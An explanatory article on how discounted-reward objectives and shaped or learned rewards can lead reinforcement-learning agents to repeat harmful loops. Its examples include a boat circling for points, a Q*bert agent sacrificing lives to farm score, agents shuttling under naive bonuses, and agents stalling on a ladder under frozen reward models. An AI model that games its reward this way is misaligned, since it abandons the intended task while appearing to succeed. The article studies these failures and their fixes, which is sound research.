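# Whether maximising discounted expected reward can favour harmful repeated behaviour

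## What does a discounted reward objective tell an agent to do?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. The program is called the agent, everything it acts on is its environment, and the reward is a number it receives after each action. Because an action can change which rewards are available later, the objective is to maximise a sum of future rewards. In the most common version, each reward counts for less the later it comes. Economists describe a rational chooser in much the same way, with utility in place of reward.

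A discounted reward objective can rank repeating a harmful action forever above everything else the agent could do. Whether it does depends on the rewards, how steeply it discounts later rewards, and what counts as harm.

### A pump with two speeds

The usual model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (Blackwell, 1962) describes a version similar to those in current textbooks. A system has a finite number of states. Once a day, say, someone observes the current state and picks an action from a finite set. The action brings an immediate income, and the system moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the present state and the action. A unit of income n days ahead is worth βⁿ today, where 0 ≤ β < 1. Reinforcement learning researchers usually write γ for β and call it the discount factor.

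Take a pump that is either sound or worn:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Run slowly | 2 | Sound |
| Sound | Run fast | 3 | Sound or worn, with equal chances |
| Worn | Repair | −1 | Sound |

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The only real choice here comes when the pump is sound, so the simplest policies are "always slow" and "always fast". The discounted return is the sum of the rewards from now on, with weights that shrink by a factor of γ at each step:

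G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The value of a state under a policy π, written V^π(s), is the expected discounted return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. The objective is to find the policy with the highest value. "Always slow" earns a constant reward of 2 per step, so its value is 2/(1−γ), which is 20 at γ = 0.9.

For anything less regular one uses the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. In words: the value of a state, for an agent that acts as well as possible, is the reward of the best action plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows. In symbols, with P(s′|s,a) for the probability of landing in s′:

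V\*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V\*(s′) ], summing over the possible next states s′

For the pump this gives two equations:

V\*(sound) = max { 2 + γV\*(sound), 3 + γ[½V\*(sound) + ½V\*(worn)] }

V\*(worn) = −1 + γV\*(sound)

At γ = 0.9, the optimal values are 20 for the sound pump and 17 for the worn one. Running fast once and slowly ever after would yield 3 + 0.9 × 18.5 = 19.65, which is less than 20, so it is better to run slowly from the start. At γ = 0.5, the values are 4.4 and 1.2. One slow step then yields only 2 + 0.5 × 4.4 = 4.2, and the best policy is to run fast, break the pump, mend it and run fast again. The best policy switches at γ = 2/3 because of the change in discount factor alone, since the pump is the same in both cases.

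### How quickly the weights fall

An agent with γ near zero is short-sighted, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, and one with γ near one gives later rewards more weight. The differences between values that all look close to one are large. This is what a reward of 1 contributes to the return when it lies some way off:

| γ | 10 steps away | 100 steps away | 1,000 steps away | Effective horizon |
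|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.000027 | about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 10 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.000043 | 100 steps |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 1,000 steps |

The effective horizon is 1/(1−γ), which is also the sum of all the weights. It is a rough measure, because the steps inside it carry only a little under two thirds of the total weight. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, show that if no reward exceeds r_max, an agent that ignores everything after step τ misjudges the return by at most γ^τ · r_max/(1−γ). Reducing this bound to one per cent of the largest possible return takes 44 steps at γ = 0.9, 459 at 0.99 and 4,603 at 0.999.

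The discount factor sets the horizon in steps, so its length in time depends on how long each step lasts. With γ = 0.99, an agent that makes one decision a day has a horizon of about three months, while a robot that makes twenty decisions a second has a horizon of five seconds. A discount factor of 0.99 is common. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), a study of agents that adjust the settings of a genetic algorithm, treats it as the default.

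### Three readings of γ

One explanation for the value of γ is that it expresses a time preference, which Dohmen and Trivedi (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Depreciating Assets*, define as the tendency to want good outcomes sooner and bad ones later, all else being equal. This matters for harm because an agent that prefers bad outcomes later gains something merely by delaying them. Dewanto and Gallagher also include inflation, the risk that a business fails, and interest under time preference, with (1−γ)/γ as the interest rate (about 1.01 per cent a step at γ = 0.99). Those are reasons why a later reward may buy less or may not arrive. Pure time preference means caring less about something only because it is later, and economists and philosophers dispute whether that is rational.

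On another reading the agent is not impatient at all, and the process may simply stop. Suppose that after every step it ends with probability 1−γ, whatever the agent does. Let T be the number of steps that take place. For the reward at step t to arrive, the process must survive t chances of ending, so

P(T > t) = γᵗ

The agent wants the largest expected total return, with no discounting. Each reward enters that total only if the process gets that far, so

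E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1} ] = Σ P(T > t) · E[rₜ] = Σ γᵗ · E[rₜ]

The right-hand side is the discounted objective. T has a geometric distribution, with mean 1/(1−γ), so on this reading the effective horizon is the agent's life expectancy. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) derives the same identity for a decision maker who gathers "fitness" over an uncertain lifetime, and calculates that a factor of 0.95 corresponds to a mean lifetime of 19 periods. (That count leaves out the current period; with it the figure is 20, as the formula requires.)

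The identity holds only if the chance of ending is constant, known and outside the agent's control. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that a single γ can misdescribe cases in which termination depends on states or actions. For example, if a pump might explode at high speed, the modeller has to include the explosion in the transition probabilities. Uncertainty about the rate of termination also changes the formula. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022), the discount function is the probability of having survived so far. This function is exponential if the rate is known and constant. If the rate is unknown and beliefs about it follow a gamma distribution, the function is hyperbolic, falling steeply at first and then flattening.

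The last reading treats discounting as a mathematical convenience. Rewards of 1 at every step and rewards of 2 at every step both add up to infinity over an endless future, so their plain sums can't be used to rank them. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, every return is finite. Discounting also makes it possible to solve the Bellman equation by repetition. An algorithm can start from any guess at the values, put it into the right-hand side, use the result as the next guess, and repeat. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ (a property called contraction), so the guesses converge on the one correct answer. Cutting the error to a hundredth takes at most 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and at most 4,603 at γ = 0.999. When the agent has to learn from samples, a lower γ also makes its estimates less noisy but biases them.

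Practitioners lower γ for reasons unrelated to what anyone wants. The thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that the discount factor should ideally come from the task, but that with neural networks a lower one usually gives more stable performance, even if the objective includes no discounting. In the genetic-algorithm experiments, larger factors also made long-range planning easier but learning less stable. Dewanto and Gallagher call such a factor artificial because it belongs to the solution method and not to the environment.

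Textbooks tend to run these reasons together. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) justifies γ within a few sentences by the uncertainty of the future, the apparent preference of humans and animals for immediate reward, the interest that early money earns, and easier theory. The choice of reason doesn't affect how a policy is computed, since all of them lead to the same sum and the same ranking, but it matters a good deal when judging the policy. Suppose a harm 100 steps away has a weight of 0.37. If γ is the chance of surviving each step, the harm never happens in 63 cases out of 100. If γ is a time preference, the harm happens but is given less weight because the agent prefers earlier rewards. If somebody chose γ to keep training stable, the harm also happens and gets the same reduced weight, although nobody intended to treat it as less important.

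### Why the best policy repeats itself

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* proves that in a finite MDP with a discounted objective, some policy that picks one definite action in each state, depending only on that state, does at least as well as every other policy from every starting state. The other policies include those that use the whole history, count past breakdowns, or choose actions at random.

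The proof uses the Markov property, under which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Once the agent reaches a state s′, its future rewards depend only on s′ and its later actions, so the most it can expect from then on is V\*(s′), however it got there. The best action in the preceding state s is therefore the one that maximises r(s,a) plus γ times the expected V\*(s′), which does not depend on the history either. The same argument applies at every later step, so an agent that follows this rule in every state achieves V\*(s) from every state s.

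Hence an action that is best once in a state is best every time the agent returns to that state, even if the action is harmful. At γ = 0.5 the agent runs the sound pump fast on the first day and does so again after the hundredth repair. The earlier breakdowns don't change its choice, because they are not part of the state and the expected future is the same as it was on the first day.

Discounting with a constant γ sets no deadline, and the argument relies on this. With a fixed deadline, the best action would depend on how many steps were left. Dewanto and Gallagher give the example of basketball, where a shot from beyond half court is the right choice only in the final seconds.

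The theorem guarantees only that at least one optimal policy has this repetitive form. Where two actions tie, a policy that alternates between them is equally good. The result also requires the state to contain everything that matters for the future. If each repair left the pump slightly weaker, "sound" would have to be split into separate states, such as "sound after one repair" and "sound after two", and the best action could well change after enough repairs. Damage that accumulates in the state can therefore end the repetition, provided that it reduces reward enough, and soon enough, to outweigh the gain.

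### Endorsement and failed learning

An objective endorses a behaviour if a policy that maximises the objective behaves that way. This is a claim about how the objective ranks policies, not about whether anyone approves of the behaviour. One can check it by calculation, without training anything.

A trained agent may also repeat a harmful action because it learned badly. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that reinforcement learning algorithms "can converge to suboptimal policies without diagnostic indication", so an agent stuck in a poor habit may look like one that has finished learning. Suppose two controllers both always run their pumps fast. The first has γ = 0.5, and running fast is its optimal policy, with a value of 4.4 against 4 for always running slow. The second has γ = 0.9 and hardly ever tried the slow setting, so it never learned that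 always running slow is worth 20, while its current policy is worth about 17.6. More exploration or a better algorithm would correct the second controller, but would only make the first wear out its pump more reliably.

Discounting can also improve behaviour by breaking ties. If an agent gets a reward of 1 for leaving a maze and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, every route that eventually gets out has a return of 1, so an hour of wandering is as good as the shortest path. With γ below 1, an exit d steps away is worth γᵈ, so only the shortest path is optimal.

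### Harm by whose measure?

Three yardsticks are in use, and they can disagree about the same policy.

The narrowest measure is the agent's own rewards, summed without discounting. Over 300 steps the fast pump earns about 500 and the slow one 600, so by this measure the γ = 0.5 controller harms itself by running fast. Over an endless run both totals are infinite, so the comparison has to use reward per step. The result also depends on what γ represents. If the pump has an even chance of being scrapped after each step, it almost certainly won't last 300 steps, and running fast has the higher expected total.

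A designer will care more about the true reward, which would express what the designer wants, than about the proxy reward the agent receives. Suppose the rewards of 2 for running slow and 3 for running fast count litres past a meter, but the owner wants litres in the tank, and a leaking joint loses half the flow at high speed. The true reward for running fast is then 1.5, so running slow is better at every γ. The agent runs slow when γ is above 2/3, but only because wear happens to reduce the proxy reward enough. If the pump never wore out, the agent would run it fast at every γ and lose half the flow.

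Then there are the people whom the reward leaves out altogether. Suppose that fast running also fills the neighbours' houses with fumes, a harm of size h that appears neither in the reward r nor in the transition probabilities P. Two lines are enough to show what discounting can do about it:

The objective is J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) ], which depends only on r, P, γ and the policy π.

Raising h from zero to a million changes neither r nor P, so J(π) stays the same for every π and γ, and the ranking of policies does not change.

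A discount factor changes how much each reward counts, but it cannot add a reward that the objective leaves out. The fumes therefore matter to the calculation only if they affect the agent's future rewards, for instance because the neighbours complain and the council shuts the pump down. Even then, they count only as much as the lost litres, which may have little to do with how bad the fumes are for the neighbours.

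## When does going round in a loop pay more than finishing the task?

A loop is a sequence of actions that ends in the state where it began, so an agent can repeat it indefinitely. If each lap gives some reward, the agent keeps collecting it for as long as it circles. Reaching a goal usually gives a reward only once and then ends the episode (one run of the task).

Suppose a loop pays c at once and again every k steps. Its discounted return is a geometric series:

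Loop = c + γᵏc + γ²ᵏc + … = c/(1−γᵏ)

A goal that pays R after n steps and ends the episode is worth

Goal = γⁿR

Now let the loop pay 1 at every step, and let the goal pay 100 and lie ten steps away:

| γ | Loop | Goal | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.6 | Loop |
| 0.9 | 10 | 34.9 | Goal |
| 0.99 | 100 | 90.4 | Loop |

Finishing the task has a higher discounted return than looping only when γ is between about 0.72 and 0.989. Below that range, the reward for finishing, ten steps away, is discounted so heavily that the loop is worth more. Above it, later rewards are discounted so little that the loop's endless small rewards add up to more than the single large reward for finishing. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore makes the agent switch from finishing the task to looping.

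For every loop with a positive reward, there is an upper limit on γ above which looping is worth more than reaching the goal. The goal is never worth more than R, while the loop's value grows without bound as γ approaches 1. When γ is close to 1, the loop is worth roughly its reward per step, c/k, times the effective horizon. A loop that gives a thousandth of a point per step is therefore worth more than a goal of 100 once the effective horizon passes about 100,000 steps. The middle range of γ, where the goal is worth more, may not exist. If the goal in the example gave a reward of less than about 28.5, the loop would be worth more at every γ.

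One might expect the agent to do a few laps for profit and then collect the goal as well. With a constant γ this is never better than both of the pure plans. An agent that does m laps and then heads for the goal gets

(1 − γᵐᵏ) × Loop + γᵐᵏ × Goal

which is a weighted average of the two values, so it can't exceed the larger one. If the first lap is worth doing, so is every later one. A deadline changes this. With a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the best plan is to circle until there is just enough time left to reach the goal.

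### Rewards for getting closer

Designers often create paying loops while trying to help. An agent that gets a reward only at the goal learns nothing until it stumbles on it, so they add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. (A reward that a program learns from human judgments can contain a paying loop too.)

Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a bicycle that can move left or right along a row of four positions, with the goal beyond the last. Each move along the row gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move to the right along the row. A move to the right then gives 2 and a move to the left still gives −1, so going forward and back again gives a total of 1. Without discounting, the bicycle can accumulate unlimited reward by going back and forth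 forever and never reaching the goal.

With discounting, the loop gives more reward than riding to the goal only if γ is above about 0.995. At γ = 0.99, a bicycle in the first position gets a discounted reward of about 51 from going back and forth and about 103 from riding to the goal. At γ = 0.999, it gets about 501 and 106. The loop doesn't give more at low γ here because riding to the goal also gives reward from the first step.

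Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) describe a real precedent for this example in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they say they first rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning the reward while it approached the goal and losing nothing on the way back. Their algorithm, Sarsa(λ), estimates the discounted return from each state and action, so the objective was discounted unless they set γ to exactly 1.

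Later retellings have changed the story a little. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) says the bicycle obtains "infinite reward" by riding in small circles near the goal. In the original, the bicycle circled near the start, and with γ below 1 the return from circling is finite.

### The boat and the sacrificed lives

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei trained an agent on the score of the boat-racing video game CoastRunners and described the result in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and no direct reward for progress round the course, though most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it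 caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

Clark and Amodei name neither the learning algorithm nor a discount factor, so it is unclear whether the training objective was discounted. The scores they compare are undiscounted totals. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy from racing to circling. That suggests a bonus added to a reward for finishing, whereas the original account describes only the game's own score. In the formula, the finishing reward R was missing or very small. If R = 0, a loop with positive reward has a higher return than finishing at every γ, so the discount factor did not cause the problem here.

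In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks to play the arcade game Q\*bert with an undiscounted objective. Their evolution strategy makes 798 randomly altered copies of a network, lets each copy play, and moves the network towards a weighted average of the 50 that score highest over a whole episode of at most 25,000 steps. Each point counts the same whenever it comes, so the time limit acts as the horizon. In the example at the start of this section, a loop that gives a reward of 1 per step would be worth up to 25,000, compared with 100 for the goal.

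One of the resulting agents gathered some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was beside it, then jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra one, and the agent kept repeating this.

The agent can keep repeating the jump because the extra life replaces the one it loses. If each jump had left it with one fewer life, the damage would have built up in the state and the game would soon have ended. The loop also depends on a training decision by Chrabaszcz and colleagues, who let an episode continue after a death so that agents could learn strategies spanning several lives. If the first death had ended the episode, the agent could not have earned more points by repeating the jump.

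Sacrificing lives evidently raises the score, but the cycle is probably not the best policy for maximising it. Another agent found a bug in the same game, Q\*bert. After the first level it hopped about, apparently at random, the platforms began to blink, and the score rose to nearly a million. The same network scored low in 22 of 30 test games. The three training runs averaged about 263,000, 16,700 and 5,100 points.

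### A bonus that can't pay for circling

The bicycle went wrong because it earned a bonus for approaching and paid nothing for retreating. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out what form a bonus must take to avoid this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher the closer s is to the goal. For a move from s to s′ the agent then receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

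F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this is safe, add up the discounted bonuses along any path s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does every other term between the first and the last. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. If the path never ends and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. If the episode ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. In both cases the total bonus is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did on the way. The objective with the bonus is therefore

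J′(π) = J(π) − Φ(s₀)

for every policy π. Each policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same and so does the optimal policy.

Setting the final potential to zero is essential. Forbes and colleagues explain that otherwise the return of an N-step episode contains an extra term, γᴺΦ(s_N), which the agent can influence by choosing where the episode ends. The agent might then choose a worthless terminal state with a high potential over the real goal.

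The same formula gives a discounted bonus of (γᵏ − 1)Φ(s) for one lap of k steps from s back to s, and a total of −Φ(s) for endless laps. The agent would get the same total bonus by going from s to the goal, so the bonus gives it no reason to prefer either. With the matching bonus in the lecture example, where γ = 1, a move to the right earns 3 more and a move to the left earns 3 less. Going forward and back then gives a total reward of −2, as it did without the bonus.

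Ng and colleagues also proved that for any bonus without this form, there is some task with the same states and actions in which the bonus changes the optimal policy. A designer who knows the task well may be able to use another kind of bonus safely, but no other kind is safe for every task.

Without discounting, the bonus Φ(s′) − Φ(s) adds up to exactly zero round any loop. In *ViStep-RL*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) use this for agents that answer questions about images in several steps, for example by reading a word in one picture and later recalling which picture contained it. Their Φ is essentially the share of subgoals for which the agent has valid evidence. They prove that losing a subgoal and regaining it earns zero net progress, while the agent is still penalised for any errors it makes in between. They compared this with a reward equal to Φ itself at every step, which rewards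 the same piece of evidence repeatedly. Agents trained on the changes in Φ completed the whole task 3.2 percentage points more often. This gap is modest, so rewarding an agent for staying put doesn't always ruin training.

Potential differences are also the only bonuses that pay nothing round every loop, as long as the agent can get from any state to any other. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) start from the requirement that every cycle sum to zero, and the step from there to a potential is short:

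1. Pick a starting state, and let Φ(s) be the sum of the bonuses along some path from there to s.
2. It doesn't matter which path. Take two of them and close each into a loop with the same way back. Both loops pay zero, so both paths must pay the same.
3. Going to s and then on to s′ is one path to s′. The bonus for that last move must therefore be Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

The proviso matters because a move that the agent can't undo isn't part of any loop. A large one-off bonus for falling into a pit is therefore loop-neutral, but it may still be enough to make the agent jump in. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a one-off bonus for a milestone, such as picking up a key, can't accumulate but can still change which path the agent prefers. They consider bonuses repeated at every step worse, because the agent can then get more reward by delaying the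 end of the episode.

Wang and colleagues study reward functions written by language models, where "reward flooding" was one of the two most common failures. They flag any training run with an average reward above 0.5 in which the agent completes the task less than a fifth of the time. They treat this as a rule of thumb, not as proof that the agent is exploiting its reward. On one small grid with lava, agents trained on a language model's first attempt at a reward function succeeded in 38 per cent of episodes, against 64 per cent for agents with no extra reward. The study doesn't show that loops caused this drop.

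### The same distance signal with and without a paying loop

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) compared the two kinds of bonus directly on two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. Both tasks use a 9 × 9 grid. In SimpleCrossing, the agent has to find the one gap in a wall. In LavaCrossing, the wall is replaced by a line of lava, and stepping into it ends the episode with no reward. Reaching the goal gives a reward between 0.1 and 1, depending on how quickly the agent gets there. An episode lasts at most 324 steps.

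The agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, with γ = 0.99. They had no memory and saw only a patch of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells. The conditions differed only in the size of that patch and the reward signal. There were ten runs for each combination of task, view and reward, 160 in all. Most of the comparisons were registered in advance.

One potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to equal −1 at the start. Another used the length of the shortest path around walls and lava. For comparison, Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a naive bonus that rewarded every reduction in straight-line distance without penalising increases, the same mistake as with the bicycle.

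Under the naive bonus an agent can shuttle between two neighbouring cells. One lap takes six actions (forward, two turns, forward, two turns) and pays at most 0.118. The loop formula gives

0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶) ≈ 2.0

If the agent is two cells from the goal and facing it, about twenty steps into the episode, walking straight in is worth about 1.2, including the bonus. Shuttling is worth 2.0, or about 1.9 after allowing for the time limit. So an agent that maximises this objective would turn back just before reaching the goal.

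None of the 20 runs with the naive bonus learned either task. At the end of training, the agents went round in loops in nearly every test episode. In episodes that ran out of time, they collected 11.0 to 11.5 points of bonus. Two-cell laps would yield at most about 6.4 points, because only 54 of them fit into 324 steps. With longer laps, fewer of the episode's actions are turns. Going three cells out and three back takes ten actions and, repeated for a whole episode, yields about 11.5 points, so the agents had probably found a similar loop.

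On SimpleCrossing, all ten agents without a bonus learned the task with the same view, as did all ten with the straight-line potential, which makes the comparison clean. LavaCrossing was harder for all the agents, but only one of ten runs failed completely without a bonus, and three of ten with the straight-line potential. The naive agents also died least. In the first 500,000 steps of training, they ended 8 per cent of their episodes in lava, compared with 23 per cent for agents without a bonus. An agent that collects reward by going round in a loop can collect no more once the episode ends, whether in lava or at the goal.

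A correct potential could make early training more dangerous. The potential must be zero at terminal states and is negative everywhere else, so stepping into lava brings an immediate bonus. With the straight-line potential, this bonus is about 0.5 halfway along the route, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The discounted bonuses over a whole episode add up to 1 whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never optimal. But an agent that has barely begun to learn responds to the immediate bonus. With the straight-line potential and the larger view, 53 per cent of early episodes ended in lava.

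On LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential raised the success rate, averaged over training, from 0.56 to 0.84 with the larger view and from 0.44 to 0.79 with the smaller one. The straight-line potential brought no clear gain, since it often pulls the agent towards the barrier instead of the gap.

### Loops that the objective does not endorse

On SimpleCrossing with the smaller view, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned the task. Those agents circled until time ran out in almost every episode, much like the agents with the naive bonus, even though the shortest-path bonus had exactly the form that Ng and colleagues prescribe.

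The discounted objective ranks circling well below finishing. An agent that reaches the goal in about twenty steps gets 1 in bonuses plus roughly 0.8 for the task, while an agent that circles until the end gets just under 1 in bonuses and nothing else. The small view did not make the task impossible, because the other seven runs ended with success rates of 94 to 100 per cent. A better learner would therefore stop circling here, whereas under the naive bonus it would get more reward from circling.

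The difference between discounted and undiscounted totals was a plausible cause of the failures. The potential is negative, so with γ = 0.99 the agent receives a small bonus even for standing still, equal to 1 per cent of its distance from the goal as a fraction of the starting distance. These bonuses cancel over a whole episode only if the objective discounts rewards at the same rate, so they do not cancel in a plain sum. In the failed runs, episodes that timed out collected 2.51 to 2.77 points without discounting, while episodes that reached the goal collected only 2.11 to 2.14. PPO learns from individual steps and short stretches of reward, so the small bonuses might have skewed its training.

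Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this by adding 1 to the potential of every state except the terminal ones, which turned the bonus for standing still into a small penalty. Two of ten new runs still never learned the task, while all ten agents without any bonus had learned it. Ten runs are few, and they planned this test only after seeing the first results, but the small bonus for standing still clearly can't be the whole explanation. Two other possible explanations remain untested. The part of PPO that predicts future reward may be unable to estimate the potential, which depends on the whole map, from such a small view, or the automatic rescaling of rewards during training may distort the bonus.

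## How can a reward learned from people keep an agent in a bad state?

Designers wrote the bonuses for the bicycle and the grid worlds by hand. For many tasks nobody can write down a suitable reward, so a program estimates one from people's judgments. This estimate, called a reward model, serves as the agent's proxy reward. By approving of steps that usually lead to good outcomes, people may unknowingly create loops that the agent can repeat to collect more reward.

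### Fitting a reward to choices

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used a common method of this kind. An annotator watches two clips of an agent playing a video game, each 25 steps or about 1.7 seconds long, and picks the better one. The reward model is a neural network that gives a number to every screen. Adding up the numbers over the two clips gives totals R₁ and R₂, and the method assumes that the annotator prefers the first clip with probability

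exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. Equal totals give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Adding the same constant to the reward for every screen doesn't change the probabilities, so the choices can't determine the reward's zero point. Ibarz and colleagues set the average reward to zero.

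The method also assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards inside it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that sees only the choice can't tell which. If it wrongly concludes that she enjoys vegetables more, it will keep serving them when it should be looking for a healthier ice cream.

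To see what such choices do to a reward model, Marklund and colleagues assume a person who judges a clip by the rewards in it plus the value V\* of the state where it ends, meaning what the best policy could still earn from there. Suppose the person compares two single moves from the same state, one leading to a and the other to b. The reward in the starting state is common to both and cancels. Writing σ(x) for 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which is the formula above in terms of the difference, and r̂ for the learned reward:

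The person prefers a with probability σ(V\*(a) − V\*(b)).

The reward model predicts σ(r̂(a) − r̂(b)).

With unlimited data, the best fit gives r̂(a) − r̂(b) = V\*(a) − V\*(b). If the comparisons link all the states together, r̂ equals V\* up to a constant. The agent then gets the whole future value of a state as a reward at every step it spends there, whereas a safe shaping bonus gives it only the change in potential. Marklund and colleagues say that with longer clips, the fit gives some mixture of reward and value.

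### A step on the way that pays too well

The central example has three states and two actions. A person wants an instrumental goal as a means to something else, and a terminal goal for its own sake.

| State | True reward | "Move" leads to | "Stay" leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Instrumental goal with probability ε, otherwise no change | Common state |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Terminal goal | Instrumental goal |
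| Terminal goal | M | Common state | Common state |

Let M = 100 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves spends on average 100 of every 102 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 99 over those 102 steps, or about 0.97 a step, and no policy does better. The worst policy is to move to the instrumental goal and stay there, which earns −1 a step.

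Suppose the proxy reward is correct for the common state and the terminal goal but gives x at the instrumental goal. The agent gets x per step by staying there and an average of (x + 100)/102 per step by going round, so staying is better when x is above 100/101, or about 0.99. An error of two points is therefore enough to make the agent stay forever in a state that the person dislikes. The terminal goal is worth 100 points, but the agent can collect them only about once in 102 steps.

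The error is much larger when a reward model is fitted to the choices of a forward-looking person. Relative to the common state, the instrumental goal has a value of 97.1 and the terminal goal 99.0. The values are close because the instrumental goal is one step from the terminal goal. If the agent receives these values as rewards, staying at the instrumental goal yields 97.1 a step and going round yields 1.9.

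Marklund and colleagues also prove a result for much milder errors. They say that a proxy conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from its scale and zero point, it equals

(1−β) × true reward + β × V\*

In the example with M = 100, a β of just over 0.02 makes staying optimal. The theorem holds for any minimum degree of conflation above zero. If M is large enough and ε small enough for that minimum, every policy that maximises the average proxy reward has a true average reward of −1, the lowest possible. The proof uses ε < β/3 and M > 9/β², so for a β of 0.1 it covers every ε below about 0.033 with M above 900. These bounds are sufficient but not necessary, since staying can be optimal well outside them, as in the example.

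The theorem is about average reward, the long-run reward per step, but staying at the instrumental goal also maximises discounted proxy reward when γ is close enough to 1. The threshold depends on the size of the error. If the proxy gives a reward of 5 at the instrumental goal, a discounting agent continues to the terminal goal when γ is below about 0.96 and stays at the instrumental goal when γ is higher.

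The proof also covers only this one environment. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever the agent can't often visit the states with high reward but can often visit some state that has high value and a reward well below average. They leave a general theorem to future work and concede that their exact definition of conflation is probably too strict for real reward models.

Rewarding good actions instead of good states would avoid the problem in principle. The advantage of an action is the value of taking it minus the value of acting optimally. In the example, moving on from the instrumental goal has an advantage of 0 and staying there has an advantage of about −2, so an agent that receives advantages as rewards moves on. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Knox and others note that rewarding an agent with the exact advantage function preserves the optimal policy.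 Knox and others also found that agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated that function.

### A ladder, a window and a hypothetical therapist

Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games, using recordings of an expert player and rewards learned from comparisons between clips of play. In most runs, a program made these comparisons, preferring the clip with more points. The researchers then froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents trained while the model was still being updated. Their game scores collapsed while the reward they received from the model rose.

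Marklund and colleagues describe two of these failures. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, the agent paced left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him. In the conference version of the paper, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) add that a video of the ladder agent shows a high proxy reward as it climbs, which suggests that the model was rewarding the agent for approaching the key.

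However, human foresight probably didn't cause the ladder problem. Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the best of several runs, and the setups with human annotators seem to have had only one run each. The frozen model's labels therefore most likely came from the scoring program, which does not look ahead. The total for a clip doesn't show which of its 25 screens earned the points, so the model may have learned to reward screens that merely came before them. Some setups also automatically ranked expert clips above the agent's early clips, which could have taught the model to reward anything the expert passed on the way, including ladders.

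The runs with human annotators are better evidence about people. Ibarz and colleagues told the annotators to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but the annotators still preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. The agent played clearly worse with human labels than with the program's labels in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, although labelling mistakes also contributed in Montezuma's Revenge.

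Ibarz and colleagues found that agents went on exploiting loopholes only when the reward model was frozen. If annotators keep labelling new clips, they can rate a loop lower soon after the agent discovers it. But they have to recognise it first, and in a 1.7-second clip, an agent climbing the same ladder for the hundredth time may seem to be making progress.

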